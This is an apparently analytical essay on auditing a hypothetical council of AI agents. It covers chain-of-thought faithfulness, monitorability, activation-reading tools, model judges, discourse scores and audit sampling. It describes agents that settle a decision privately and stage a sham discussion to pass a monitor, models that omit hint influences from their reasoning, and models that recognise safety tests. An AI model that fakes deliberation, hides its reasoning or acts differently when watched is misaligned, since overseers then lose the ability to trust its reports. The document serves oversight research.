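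The location of the instruction may matter too. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning text reflects a cue about someone's preference more or less faithfully depending on where and how the model receives the cue. The operator should therefore leave a suspect instruction in its original place when testing its effect. An agent that mentions a preference it received in one message may not mention the same preference if it comes from a standing prompt.

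A model could also have a closed mind because of its training. The stronger objections would still reveal the problem, but the operator couldn't fix it by editing the prompt.

### Comparing stated reasons with measured influences

Asking an agent why it voted for Tuesday may not reveal its actual reason. The Regulatory Review's *AI as "Arbitrary" Intelligence* (2026) warns that the reason a model gives is not guaranteed to be the one it used. Ascher, in *A Judicial Wakeup Call on Government by AI*, argues that a model may be unsuitable for a task if the agency using it has no practicable way to tell whether its output is accurate and reliable. An agent's explanation of its own vote is this kind of output, so it needs an outside check.

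Let S be the set of factors that the council stated as its reasons, and M the set of factors that measurably change its decision when the operator alters them in replays. Two differences between the sets are informative:

- S \ M contains stated reasons with no measurable influence.
- M \ S contains influences that the council didn't state.

Suppose the council cites the leak and the crew's free days. Replays show that the free days and an uncited memo about overtime costs matter, but the leak doesn't. The leak is in S \ M and the memo is in M \ S. The clinic can reasonably ask why nobody mentioned the memo.

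Neither difference proves bad faith. If the leak and the free days would each have been enough to justify Tuesday, changing either one alone has no effect, so both reasons seem to have had no influence even though they were genuine. The operator has to change both together to see their influence. M also leaves out any influence that the operator didn't think to change. If the council follows the standard in the census case, an unstated influence matters only if the stated reasons weren't genuine. A stricter council could require its agents to state every major influence, which seems fair to the clinic because it can't respond to reasons it isn't given.

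### Does reasoning text reflect what drove the answer?

Reading the agents' reasoning text would take much less work than running hundreds of replays. To test whether this text is reliable, researchers usually ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the reasoning text acknowledges the hint.

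In earlier tests, models often failed to acknowledge that they had relied on a hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, cites acknowledgement rates as low as 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites another study in which models trained with reinforcement learning to reason admitted relying on a hint less than 20% of the time. In his own tests of open-weight models, Young searched for keywords and found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of reasoning texts but only 28.6% of final answers. He suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in their answers. A more mundane explanation is that answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, an auditor who saw only the messages between the council's agents would miss much of what their reasoning text contains.

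The high figure may overstate candour. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) warns that keyword checks can mislead, because a model may mention a hint only to compare it with an answer it has already reached. The paper also argues that reasoning text can omit a hint and still be faithful. A prefix such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B" might lead a model to look for evidence for B and then choose B because of that evidence. The text would describe the real steps but not what prompted them. This is a fair defence of reasoning text as a record of the steps, but it is less reassuring about good faith. If a memo led Agent 5 to look only for arguments for Tuesday, the clinic needs to know about the memo even if every argument was genuine.

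A deeper problem is that a model's reasoning may barely change when its answer does. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared the reasoning models gave when the same model answered the same question in opposite ways under different conditions, leaving out the passages in which the models said what their answer was based on. Pairs with opposite answers were 96% as similar as pairs with the same answer. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning became significantly less similar when its answer changed. High similarity is weaker evidence than it seems, because two arguments can share nearly all their words and differ in the one step that matters. But if Agent 5 would write almost the same paragraph before voting for Tuesday or Thursday, we can learn little from it about why Agent 5 voted as it did.

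*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* uses another method, inserting an error into the reasoning text to see whether it affects what the model writes next. If the conclusion follows the error, it depends at least partly on the text. If the model reaches its usual answer anyway, the text may not have contributed to that answer. The paper reports that how much the model relies on the text depends on the difficulty of the task. In the water council, an agent may have to write out its calculation of how long the clinic's tank will last, but it could probably choose between two free days without writing anything. Its text would then be least informative about the simple preferences that matter most to clause 7.

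Debate can make agents' stated reasons worse while largely preserving the accuracy of their answers. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Shin (2026) broke agents' responses into separate claims and checked each one against the evidence provided. In one type of debate about scientific claims, the agents kept 88% of the accuracy they had without debating, but their score for evidential support fell by 43%. A protocol that sent the agents back to the evidence kept the score within 2% of its original level. This score doesn't measure sincerity, since an agent can honestly believe an unsupported claim. People may not be able to judge sincerity by reading the texts either. When Shin asked human raters to judge how faithful the reasoning was, their agreement was at best barely better than chance (a kappa of at most 0.018, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

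Reasoning text is likely to become less useful as models improve. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several organisations, recommended monitoring this text but warned that the opportunity to do so could be lost. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concluded from two imperfect measures that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) tracked the properties that make models monitorable in the UK AI Security Institute's tests and found many of them weakening, some faster than expected.

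### A likelihood test for private reasoning

A program can also test the influence of private reasoning without judging what the text means. In *Counterfactual Likelihood Tests for Indirect Influence in Private Reasoning Channels*, Lorup (2026) used a 7-billion-parameter model that plays two roles, a proposer and a verifier. Each role reasons privately and then makes a public statement. Lorup tested whether the proposer's private reasoning affects what the verifier writes.

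Let X be the proposer's private reasoning, P its public statement and T the verifier's text. The test replaces X with private reasoning X′ from another run, keeps P and T exactly the same, and measures how much less likely T becomes. The loss for T after a context C is

ℓ(C, T) = −(1/|T|) Σ log p(tᵢ | C, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

where tᵢ are the tokens that make up T. The influence is

Δ = ℓ([X′, P], T) − ℓ([X, P], T)

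If Δ is positive, the original reasoning made the text more likely than the replacement did. For example, if T is a one-token vote with a probability of 0.9 after X and 0.6 after X′, then Δ = log(0.9/0.6), or about 0.41.

Lorup compared this with simpler tests on two versions of the model, one in which the verifier could read the proposer's private reasoning and one in which a mask blocked it.

| Sign of influence | Verifier could read the private reasoning | Mask blocked it |
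|---|---|---|
| Shared phrases, excluding those in the prompt and public statements | 64% | 54% |
| Verifier repeats a nonsense phrase planted in the private reasoning | 0% | 0% |
| Positive Δ | 54.4% | 13.6% |

Shared phrases are poor evidence that one role read the other's work, because two roles working on the same problem use the same facts and equations anyway. Planting nonsense in the text to see whether a model mentions it is also a poor test, because the model can read the nonsense and sensibly ignore it.

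An early version of the likelihood test also gave misleading results, because a replacement of a different length shifted the position of everything after it, which alone could change the probabilities. With replacements of equal length, the proposer's private reasoning still influenced the verifier in 25.3% of cases despite the mask, compared with 2.0% in the other direction. In a larger experiment with a stricter threshold, the rates were 23.6% to 39.3% and 2.3% to 7.0%, respectively. The influence passed through the model's internal representation of the public statement, which retained traces of the private reasoning even though the statement's wording stayed the same. When Lorup cut the connections from the private reasoning to the public statement, the effect was exactly zero in all 13,734 tests, as expected from the design if those connections were the only route.

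This route wouldn't exist between council agents that run separately and exchange only text, because each agent builds its own representation from the words it receives. The test could be more useful within a single agent. The operator could replace Agent 5's private reasoning with reasoning from another replay, keep its public statement, and measure how much the probability of its vote changes. A large change would suggest that the public statement omits something that affected the vote, but it wouldn't show what was missing or whether the omission was dishonest. Lorup tested only one family of small models and stresses that the method measures influence, not harm. The test also requires access to the model's probabilities.

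### Reading internal activity

If an agent's reasons don't appear in its text, they may still be detectable in its activations, the lists of numbers a model computes as it processes text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces a tool that translates these numbers into words. One copy of the model turns an activation into a description, and a second copy turns the description back into numbers. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

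Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. In one test, the model learned that an engineer who was having an affair planned to shut it down. It refused to blackmail him and gave ethical reasons. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, its reasoning text never mentioned that this might be a test, but descriptions of its activations included "safety evaluation context". The tool detected test recognition at a rate above 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations, while the rate in the model's own words was close to zero in most of them.

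This is good evidence that reasoning text can omit something the model has represented internally. It doesn't show that the ethical reasons were insincere, because information can be present in an activation without affecting the answer. Testing whether it did would require changing that information and checking whether the answer changes. The descriptions can also be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the training doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions, although other methods supported the findings in their case studies.

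Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that it has become more urgent for Anthropic to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect activations, because models are doing more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Since the tools' descriptions of activations can be wrong, the water council should treat them as leads to follow up. If a description of Agent 5's activations before the discussion reads "Tuesday is already settled", that alone is a good reason for the operator to run replays, but not to cancel the repair. An investigation started because of other evidence shouldn't end just because a description contains nothing suspicious.

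### When agents recognise a test

Replays assume that the agents behave as they would in a real meeting. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes rerunning real tasks from a saved point, with a second model simulating the tools' responses. Inconsistencies in those responses can reveal that the environment is artificial, and newer models are better at noticing them. If the crew's booking system gives slightly odd answers during a replay, the agents could likewise notice that the meeting isn't real and behave differently.

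The direction of the error is hard to predict. OpenAI found that models which often reason about how they are being evaluated respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one might expect models to behave better when they recognise a test. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing models even where the absolute rates were wrong.

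The council can check its replays against its actual decisions. Suppose it replays 40 past meetings unchanged, and the replays predict that it kept its original plan in about 24 of them. If it actually kept the plan in 36, chance is an unlikely explanation, because it would typically shift the count by only about three. Either the replays omit something the agents knew or the agents behave differently in them, and the operator should find out which before relying on a replay to clear anyone of bad faith.

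## How reliably model judges and discourse scores apply open-ended standards

Replaying one decision takes dozens of meetings. It takes less work to leave a standard such as "answer every objection" in ordinary language and have a model judge check whether a trace meets it. The judge needs only the trace and a written instruction. For clause 5, it could assess whether a reply addresses the objection and whether the reply is adequate, which a monitor can't do.

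### A judge's verdict inside a formal rule

A formal rule can treat the judge's verdict as one more label. Let addressed(i) become true when the judge decides that a reply addresses objection i. The rule

G (objection(i) → (¬vote W addressed(i)))

then blocks the vote until the judge has accepted a reply to each objection. Some systems for checking agents already have room for such labels. *AgentLTL* accepts any yes-or-no function as a predicate, and *MENTOR* (2026), which checks tool calls against temporal rules, lets designers declare which labels to extract from free text. It also links each rule to the sentence of the manual it came from, so the feedback to a blocked agent can include the original instruction.

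The logic stays exact, but its input is now an estimate, and the chance of an error grows with the number of verdicts a rule needs. If the judge wrongly rejects 5% of good replies and its errors are independent, it will reject at least one reply in about 40% of meetings where ten objections all get good replies (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

The verdict may also change if somebody asks the judge again. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026), models applied written principles to pairs of responses. When a model ran twice and found a principle relevant both times, it favoured the same response about 80% of the time. Two different models favoured the same response 72% of the time. The council should therefore log each verdict with the judge's instruction and model version, because otherwise anyone who disliked a verdict could ask for another.

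### The case for judges

*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) notes that model judges are cheaper and faster than human graders. A person might have time to audit one in twenty of the council's decisions, while a model judge could read all of them before the crew closes any mains.

Models can also apply a long definition more consistently than people do. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) wrote detailed definitions of harmful content, with worked examples and rulings on edge cases. The definition of harassment runs to over 300 lines. Three people and three models used the definitions to label 392 conversations. For non-violent crime, the people were not unanimous on 30.1% of conversations, compared with 8.4% for the models. For harassment, the rates were close, at 4.3% for the people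 and 3.8% for the models. Where the majority of people disagreed with the majority of models, the people had often chosen a neighbouring category or reacted to alarming words instead of working through the definition.

Unanimity shows that the models read the definition the same way, but the definition can still be wrong. If the council's definition of an adequate reply didn't mention water pressure, three judges could all accept a tanker that can't run the clinic's machines. Berlin and Swanda find other gaps by using disagreements between models from different companies. Software traces each disagreement to a section of the definition and drafts a correction for a person to review. The council could test its definition this way on old objections before relying on a judge for new ones.

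Model judges do well when the question is fairly definite. In *SciIntBench* (2026), two judges used a fixed rubric to decide whether 20,548 responses complied with research integrity norms. They agreed on 96% of them, with a kappa of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), the best judges agreed with people about the accuracy of answers about as closely as people agreed with each other, with a kappa of about 0.80.

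### Disagreement about open-ended standards

Agreement is much lower when the standard leaves more to interpretation. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) had three models judge whether 5,000 responses complied with the full Model Spec, OpenAI's long public document on how its models should behave. Claude 4 Sonnet found problems in 48% of the responses, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 37% and o3 in 36%. Each pair of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of responses, and the kappa across all three was 0.42.

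Most of the disagreements the researchers examined came from different readings of the Model Spec rather than carelessness. In one case, a parent asked for a science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. o3 rated the response compliant because it contained nothing false. Claude 4 Sonnet rated it non-compliant on the grounds that leaving out two established theories broke the requirement of factual accuracy. Both readings are defensible. The scenarios forced a choice between competing values, so the judges would probably agree more often on ordinary requests. But the council's instruction to "weigh the objections" is far shorter and vaguer than the Model Spec, and objections also tend to involve competing values.

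Human judgments aren't a firm standard here either, because raters often disagree. In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026), 162 people compared pairs of responses and judged which better followed a set of written principles. Individuals agreed with the majority of the others 52% to 73% of the time, depending on the test, while the model judge agreed with the majority 73% to 79% of the time. By this measure, the judge was at least as good as a typical rater. It was also slightly biased toward the researchers' own model, preferring its responses in 91% of comparisons, compared with 85% for the human majority.

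It is easier to judge whether something was done than how well it was done. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three people checked whether models' analyses of human rights cases contained the required steps, and they agreed 97% of the time. Nearly every analysis contained the steps, so high agreement was to be expected. When model judges scored how comprehensive and concise the steps were, their agreement was only 0.41 for comprehensiveness and 0.08 for conciseness on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that also works for scales.

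### Polished texts and missing facts

Judges can also agree and all be wrong. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) had three leading models score texts by 32 others. One text was an investor pitch for a Chinese company that would tutor schoolchildren for profit. The judges gave it more than 9 out of 10 and praised its formatting and its confident projections. None accounted for China's 2021 ban on this kind of business. When the judges first had to write out background knowledge on the subject, one lowered its score to 6.5 and another to 3.7, but the third still gave 9.9.

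Song and colleagues conclude that much of the agreement between judges comes from surface features such as fluency and formatting. Their main evidence is that agreement usually fell when the judges had to recall relevant knowledge first. But in that condition each judge also wrote its own scoring criteria, and they found that using separate criteria is enough to greatly reduce agreement. The pitch is more convincing evidence because the judges missed a fact that anyone can check.

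In the same way, a confident, well-organised reply to the clinic about a water tanker might pass if the judge has no information about the 2 bar of pressure that dialysis machines need. The council could reduce this risk by giving the judge the clinic's equipment manual and asking whether the tanker meets the manual's requirements, instead of whether the reply is adequate.

The judges in this study were much more reliable at comparing models than at scoring single texts. They ranked the 32 models almost identically (a correlation of 0.99), but their scores for individual texts had an average correlation of 0.72. A judge could therefore identify which of two councils generally writes better replies and still misjudge the reply to the clinic.

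### The Discourse Quality Index

Political scientists scored discussions long before language models could. The best-known method is the Discourse Quality Index (DQI), which Marco Steenbergen and colleagues published in 2003 for parliamentary debates. Trained coders score each speech in seven categories based on Habermas's ideas about good discussion.

Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, automated the index for online chat to test whether people discuss policy better after reflecting on it with a chatbot. They used Google's Gemma 4 31B as the judge to score 391 three-person discussions. They replaced the original participation category, which records whether a speaker could finish without disruption, with engagement. The table shows how closely the judge's scores for individual messages correlated with its own scores on another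 run, a second model's scores, and human raters' scores.

| Category | A message gets the top score if it | Same judge | Second model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | responds to what others said | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Level of justification | gives at least two complete justifications | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Content of justification | appeals to the common good | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
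| Respect for groups | speaks positively of the people affected | 0.76 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| Respect for demands | speaks positively of someone's proposal | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Respect for counterarguments | values some part of an opposing argument | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| Constructive politics | offers a compromise on the issue at hand | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Total | | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.70 |

The correlations fall from left to right in every row, so a judge that agrees with itself may still disagree with people. The 0.05 for respect for groups understates how often the judge and the human raters agreed, because most messages were neutral about the people affected, which leaves little variation to correlate. They gave the same score 73% of the time. On respect for counterarguments, which matters more to the clinic, they gave the same score only 43% of the time. The comparison with people covered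 just 89 messages, so all the figures in that column are rough.

Averages were again more reliable than single scores. The two models' average scores for whole groups correlated at 0.88. This was good enough for Li and colleagues' comparison, in which groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than groups that had watched an unrelated video.

Shizgal, Keinan and colleagues (2026), in *From DQI to C-DQI*, asked whether a model could write better categories than the original seven. They divided 100 transcripts of committee meetings in the Israeli parliament into segments of up to 1,500 words, and six models scored every segment. With m categories and n segments, the computational index, or C-DQI, is the plain average

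C-DQI = (1/m) Σⱼ (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢⱼ

where yᵢⱼ is the score of segment i in category j. A polite meeting can therefore make up for weak arguments.

The six models agreed least when they used the original categories (average alpha 0.40). They agreed more with categories that a model derived from academic papers (0.49) and most with categories derived from sample transcripts (0.57 to 0.58). But the categories based on transcripts partly measured different things. The models agreed best on "procedural decorum" (0.83), which covers waiting one's turn and not shouting, and hardly at all on the original category for level of justification (0.08). A council that chose its categories by how well judges agreed on them would end up measuring decorum, which is of little use for assessing AI agents because they rarely shout at each other.

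Level of justification was one of the best categories for Li and colleagues and the worst for Shizgal and colleagues. Text length may be one reason, since a chat message makes one or two points, while a 1,500-word segment may contain many arguments of varying quality. The two studies also used different models, languages and measures of agreement. Still, the council would probably do better to have each message scored separately.

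Shizgal and colleagues also compared the scores with a separate judge's assessment of whether each exchange was good or bad deliberation. The correlations were moderate, from 0.59 to 0.66, and the categories based on transcripts did no better than the others. The separate judge agreed with people on 82% of 50 test exchanges, but the researchers had discarded exchanges on which the human annotators disagreed, so the judge is probably less accurate on difficult exchanges.

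The DQI would be a weak check on the council even if every judge agreed, because its instructions tell coders not to consider whether an argument is true or persuasive. "A tanker will keep the machines running, and waiting would risk a burst main" contains two complete justifications, so it gets the top score for justification even if the tanker is useless. The staged discussion in run B would score about as well as the real one in run A.

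### Good discussion without shared reasoning

Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, tested how far good discourse scores go together with other signs of deliberation. The August 2026 paper proposes that a group must do well on three dimensions before anyone can claim that it deliberates:

- **Procedure:** the discussion is respectful, reasoned and responsive. A program called AQuA, which automates DQI scoring, measures this.
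- **Outcome:** the discussion makes members' preferences fit their reasons more consistently across the group.
- **Diversity:** the members start with different views.

The outcome measure is the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI), which political scientists developed for citizens' assemblies. Before and after the discussion, each member rates a list of considerations, usually 20 to 40 statements about the issue, and ranks the policy options. For each pair of members i and j, one correlation measures how similar their ratings are, ρ(Cᵢ, Cⱼ), and another how similar their rankings are, ρ(Pᵢ, Pⱼ). If two people's reasons are similar, their preferences should be about equally similar. With nₚ pairs, the index is

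DRI = 1 − (2/nₚ) Σ |ρ(Cᵢ, Cⱼ) − ρ(Pᵢ, Pⱼ)|

For example, three of the water council's agents initially rank the days Tuesday, Wednesday, Thursday, although Agent 3 has rather different concerns from the other two. After the discussion, Agent 3 moves Wednesday above Tuesday, but nobody's concerns have changed.

| Pair | Correlation of concerns | Correlation of rankings, before | Difference, before | Correlation of rankings, after | Difference, after |
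|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 1 and 3 | −0.2 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Sum | | | 2.0 | | 1.0 |

The index rises from 1 − (2/3) × 2.0 = −0.33 to 1 − (2/3) × 1.0 = 0.33, although the agents now agree less about the days. The index is meant to be higher when a group understands how its disagreements follow from its reasons. It doesn't measure whether the reasons are good.

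The data come from 1,980 runs in Flechtner's separate benchmark study. Each run had five agents and one of twelve topics from real citizens' assemblies. There were eleven set-ups, nine with a single model and two that mixed models from different companies. Each set-up ran five times per topic under three conditions: answering the survey twice without a discussion, discussing after a simple instruction to deliberate, and discussing after detailed instructions about good deliberation. These are the main results, with the detailed instructions where the conditions differ:

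| | AI agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Discourse quality (AQuA, 0 to 4) | 2.94 | 2.98 |
| Gain in DRI | 0.029 | 0.099 |
| Average distance between members' answers, before | 6.5 | 18.8 |
| Change in that distance | +0.26 | −1.21 |

The agents' discussions were about as good as people's, but their gain in shared reasoning was less than a third as large, and its 95% confidence interval (−0.004 to 0.076) includes zero. The gain was largest, at about 0.24, for a practical question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia, and negative for Swiss healthcare reform and for rules on begging in Uppsala. The agents also began with far more similar views than people did and moved slightly apart, whereas people moved closer together.

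In 60 further runs, Flechtner made the agents more diverse by giving each one a viewpoint based on a cluster of real participants' answers. This raised the starting distance to 27.7, well above the human figure, but the DRI didn't improve. Agreement on considerations rose while agreement on preferences stayed the same, and Flechtner infers that the agents adjusted their reasons to fit their preferences. Another possible explanation is that the instructions to hold their assigned viewpoint consistently discouraged the agents from changing their preferences.

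The gain in the main study may also have been small because the agents began with nearly the same views and had little to reconcile, rather than because they are bad at reconciling differences. A council of such agents would still have a problem, because it might have no member that shares the clinic's concerns. The comparison of 2.94 with 2.98 is only approximate, because the human discourse score comes from a different event, a European deliberative poll.

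The main result is still a serious problem for using discourse scores as evidence of deliberation. It fits the finding that agents in sealed monologues ended up with nearly the same split of opinion as agents that debated. The council could measure its own DRI by surveying the seven agents before and after each meeting, which takes much less work than replaying the meeting. One meeting would show little, but a year of good discourse scores with no gain in DRI would be a reason to investigate.

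### What an error rate means for a single decision

Suppose 10% of the council's decisions are shams, and a judge flags 80% of the shams but also 10% of the sound decisions. The table shows the results for 1,000 decisions, and how they would change if the judge flagged only 20% of the shams.

| | Judge detects 80% | Judge detects 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Shams flagged | 80 | 20 |
| Sound decisions flagged | 90 | 90 |
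| Shams passed | 20 | 80 |
| Sound decisions passed | 810 | 810 |
| Share of flagged decisions that are shams | 47% | 18% |
| Share of passed decisions that are shams | 2.4% | 9.0% |
| Share of verdicts that are correct | 89% | 83% |

If the better judge flags a decision, there is a roughly even chance that it is a sham. That is a good reason to investigate but a poor reason to cancel a repair. A pass is more informative, since it reduces the chance of a sham from 10% to 2.4%. With the weaker judge, a pass reduces that chance only to 9%, so the clinic learns almost nothing.

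The last row shows why overall accuracy is a misleading way to choose a judge. A judge that passed every decision would be right 90% of the time, more often than either of these judges, but would never catch a sham. The share of a judge's flags that are correct also depends on how common shams are. If only 1% of decisions were shams, just 7% of the better judge's flags would be correct.

Even the weaker judge has some value if the alternative is an occasional audit. It flags 20 of the 100 shams, while a human auditor who never made a mistake but could check only 5% of decisions would find about five, though without accusing anyone wrongly.

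Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If three judges had the better judge's error rates and made independent errors, a majority vote would detect about 90% of shams and wrongly flag about 3% of sound decisions. The share of flagged decisions that were shams would rise from 47% to 78%. If all three missed the same shams, as the judges missed the ban on tutoring companies, the second and third judges would add nothing.

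If a sham leaves the same trace as a sound decision, as run B nearly does, the judge is as likely to flag the sham as it is to flag the sound decision. A pass therefore does not change the probability that the decision was a sham.

The council can estimate its judge's detection rate by staging shams in replays, for example by telling the agents beforehand to keep Tuesday whatever the clinic writes. The judge would see the trace but not that instruction. If it flagged 40 out of 50 staged shams, its true detection rate for shams of that kind would probably be between 67% and 89%. The rate for real shams could be lower, because agents hiding a real decision might conduct the discussion more carefully than agents just following the operator's instruction.

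## Combining the checks and keeping them from being gamed

The seven clauses need different kinds of evidence, and some of it exists only after the council has voted. The water council could combine the checks like this:

| Clause | Type of check | Evidence needed | When it runs | Who reviews what remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Notice | Temporal rule | Timestamped trace, with a record of which agents received the notice | Before discussion opens | A city official decides unclear cases, such as a repair at half pressure |
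| 2. Quorum | Counter | Live list of connected agents | When a vote opens | An engineer checks that the list is accurate |
| 3. Tool calls | Counter for each agent | Call log with the caller's name | At every call | A city official approves the rule on retries |
| 4. Everyone affected | Coverage conditions, plus set questions about each party | Reference list for every option, delivery records, a source for each answer | Before the vote, and again when people report harm | A city official approves the list and any removals |
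| 5. Objections answered | Temporal rule, plus a model judge | Objections, replies, and documents such as the clinic's equipment manual | Before the vote | Somebody outside the council hears appeals |
| 6. Objections weighed | Replays with stronger objections and with irrelevant changes | The agents' complete saved state | After the vote, for a random sample and any decision that leads to a complaint | An independent auditor chooses the test objections and interprets the rates |
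| 7. Good faith | Comparison of published and actual prompts, replays without suspect instructions, records of kept promises | All prompts, memories and shared files | Prompts before the vote, the rest afterwards | The same auditor |

The checks that run before the vote can block it, but the replays for clauses 6 and 7 can only lead to a review. If the council votes on Friday for a Tuesday repair, the operator has time to run the replays before the crew closes the main. When a main has burst, there is no time to run them first, so the review can only improve later decisions.

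Every row also depends on the log containing the right evidence. *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (2026) uses the term "container fallacy" for the assumption that any trace will be enough. It compared six logging systems for agents that all record some kind of trace, and in three of them nobody could recover which policy an agent had acted under. Before the council relies on a check, somebody should try to find the evidence for each row in the log for a few old decisions.

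### Three grades instead of one score

The council should publish a list of findings about each decision, with one of three grades for each finding:

- **Verified:** a program checked it exactly against the trace.
- **Supported by evidence:** a judge or a set of replays supports it, and the council publishes the judge's error rates or the number of runs.
- **Not checked:** nobody tested it for this decision.

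Breaches and suspected breaches go on a separate list.

One clause may need several grades. For clause 5, the program could verify that every objection had a reply before the vote, but evidence could only support, not verify, the claim that the replies were adequate. The wording of a finding also has to stay close to what the program checked. For run B, where the agents had chosen Tuesday beforehand in a shared file, the verified finding could be only that notice came before discussion on the trace.

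A single compliance score, like the one in *AgentLTL*, would hide these differences. Suppose one council checks only clauses 1 to 3 and passes them all. Another checks all seven and fails one because it gave an objection too little weight. If the score leaves out unchecked clauses, the first council gets 100% and the second gets 86% (6/7), so an operator can raise the score by checking less. If unchecked clauses count as failures, a council that never ran a replay gets the same mark for clause 6 as one whose replays showed that it ignored the clinic.

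Easy rules can also outweigh hard ones. An operator could split clauses 1 to 3 into 30 small checks and pass them all. If it then failed only clause 6, its equally weighted score would still be 33/34, or 97%.

### Probabilities of violation and grades of evidence

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose a number of a different kind. Before an agent acts, each policy j returns a probability πⱼ that the action would violate it, given what has happened so far. The system combines these into

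v = 1 − Π (1 − πⱼ)

and then allows the action, blocks it, or pauses to ask a person. An organisation also sets a risk budget, which is the expected number of violations it will tolerate. A city might accept one a year, for example.

The formula for v gives the probability of at least one violation only if violations are independent. A council that fixes its decisions in advance will probably break several clauses at once. If each of the council's seven clauses had a 10% chance of being violated, v would be 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%, but if the seven violations always occurred together, the true probability would be 10%.

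The larger problem is getting calibrated probabilities. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that the scores in their system currently indicate how serious a concern is and don't correspond to measured violation rates. Calibrating them would require many traces that people had already labelled as violations or not. Such labelling is feasible for missing approvals, but people would often disagree about whether a council weighed an objection.

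*Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI* (Solozobov, 2026) grades the evidence about a system's decisions rather than the system's conduct. After a decision, the method checks whether the records are enough to answer a question that an outsider is entitled to ask, such as who authorised an action. The evidence for each property of the decision can be complete, partial, missing, opaque or conflicting. The system's overall level is the lowest among the properties that the questions concern, so good evidence for some of them can't make up for a serious gap in another.

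The same method also has a completeness score, which does average over seven properties and gives full marks for opaque evidence. The model's reasoning was opaque in all 140 of Solozobov's synthetic scenarios, so these marks added 14.3 percentage points to every score. Groups of agents working across several software systems had the lowest score, 53.6%, and would have scored 39.3% without them. Solozobov justifies the full marks by arguing that the method substitutes a record of what the agent could see and was allowed to do. This is reasonable when the question is who authorised an action, but clause 7 is partly about the reasoning itself.

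Neither proposal can replace the list of findings. The clinic would learn little even from Solozobov's rule of taking the lowest grade, because most decisions would be graded "not checked" if the operator replays only a sample.

### How many decisions to audit

Random audits can put an upper limit on the council's failure rate, even if most of its decisions never get a full review. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n randomly chosen decisions are all sound is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 5% and n = 60, that is 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. An auditor who examines 60 random decisions and finds no failures can therefore be 95% confident that the council's failure rate is below about 5%. At the same confidence level, ruling out a rate of 10% takes 29 audited decisions with no failures, and ruling out 1% takes 299. One failure among the 60 raises the upper limit from about 5% to just under 8%.

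A council that makes 300 decisions a year could reach 60 audits in a year by examining one decision in five. It could also examine one in ten for two years, but the result would then be an average over both years, and changing the model or prompt would be a reason to restart the count. Even a failure rate just under 5% could mean 14 failures a year.

The calculation assumes that the auditor never misses a failure. If the auditor detects only a share d of failures, the limit becomes about 4.9%/d, which is 6% for an auditor who detects 80% of them and 24% for one who detects 20%. The sample must also be random. The council should also audit decisions that led to complaints, but count them separately because they are more likely to contain failures.

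### Procedures that exist mainly on paper

Human organisations did something like run B long before AI agents existed. Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations adopt many formal structures because society expects them. These structures bring legitimacy and money whether or not they help with the work, and following them closely can hinder it. Organisations therefore let their daily work diverge from the formal structure, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. In one of their examples, hospitals define their task as treating patients rather than curing them, and try to ignore information about cure rates.

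Decoupling can happen without dishonesty. Staff solve practical problems informally and trust each other to do their jobs, which may work better than applying rules that don't fit. Similarly, a council's agents could settle the day in a shared file because it's quick, then hold the formal discussion because the monitor won't open the vote without it.

Meyer and Rowan also explain why inspections may not be thorough. An inspection implies that people might not be acting in good faith, and it can uncover embarrassing facts. Organisations therefore avoid inspections or turn them into ceremonies, and outsiders such as accrediting agencies often go along with this. A city that has told residents its water council is fair has a similar reason to keep the audits shallow.

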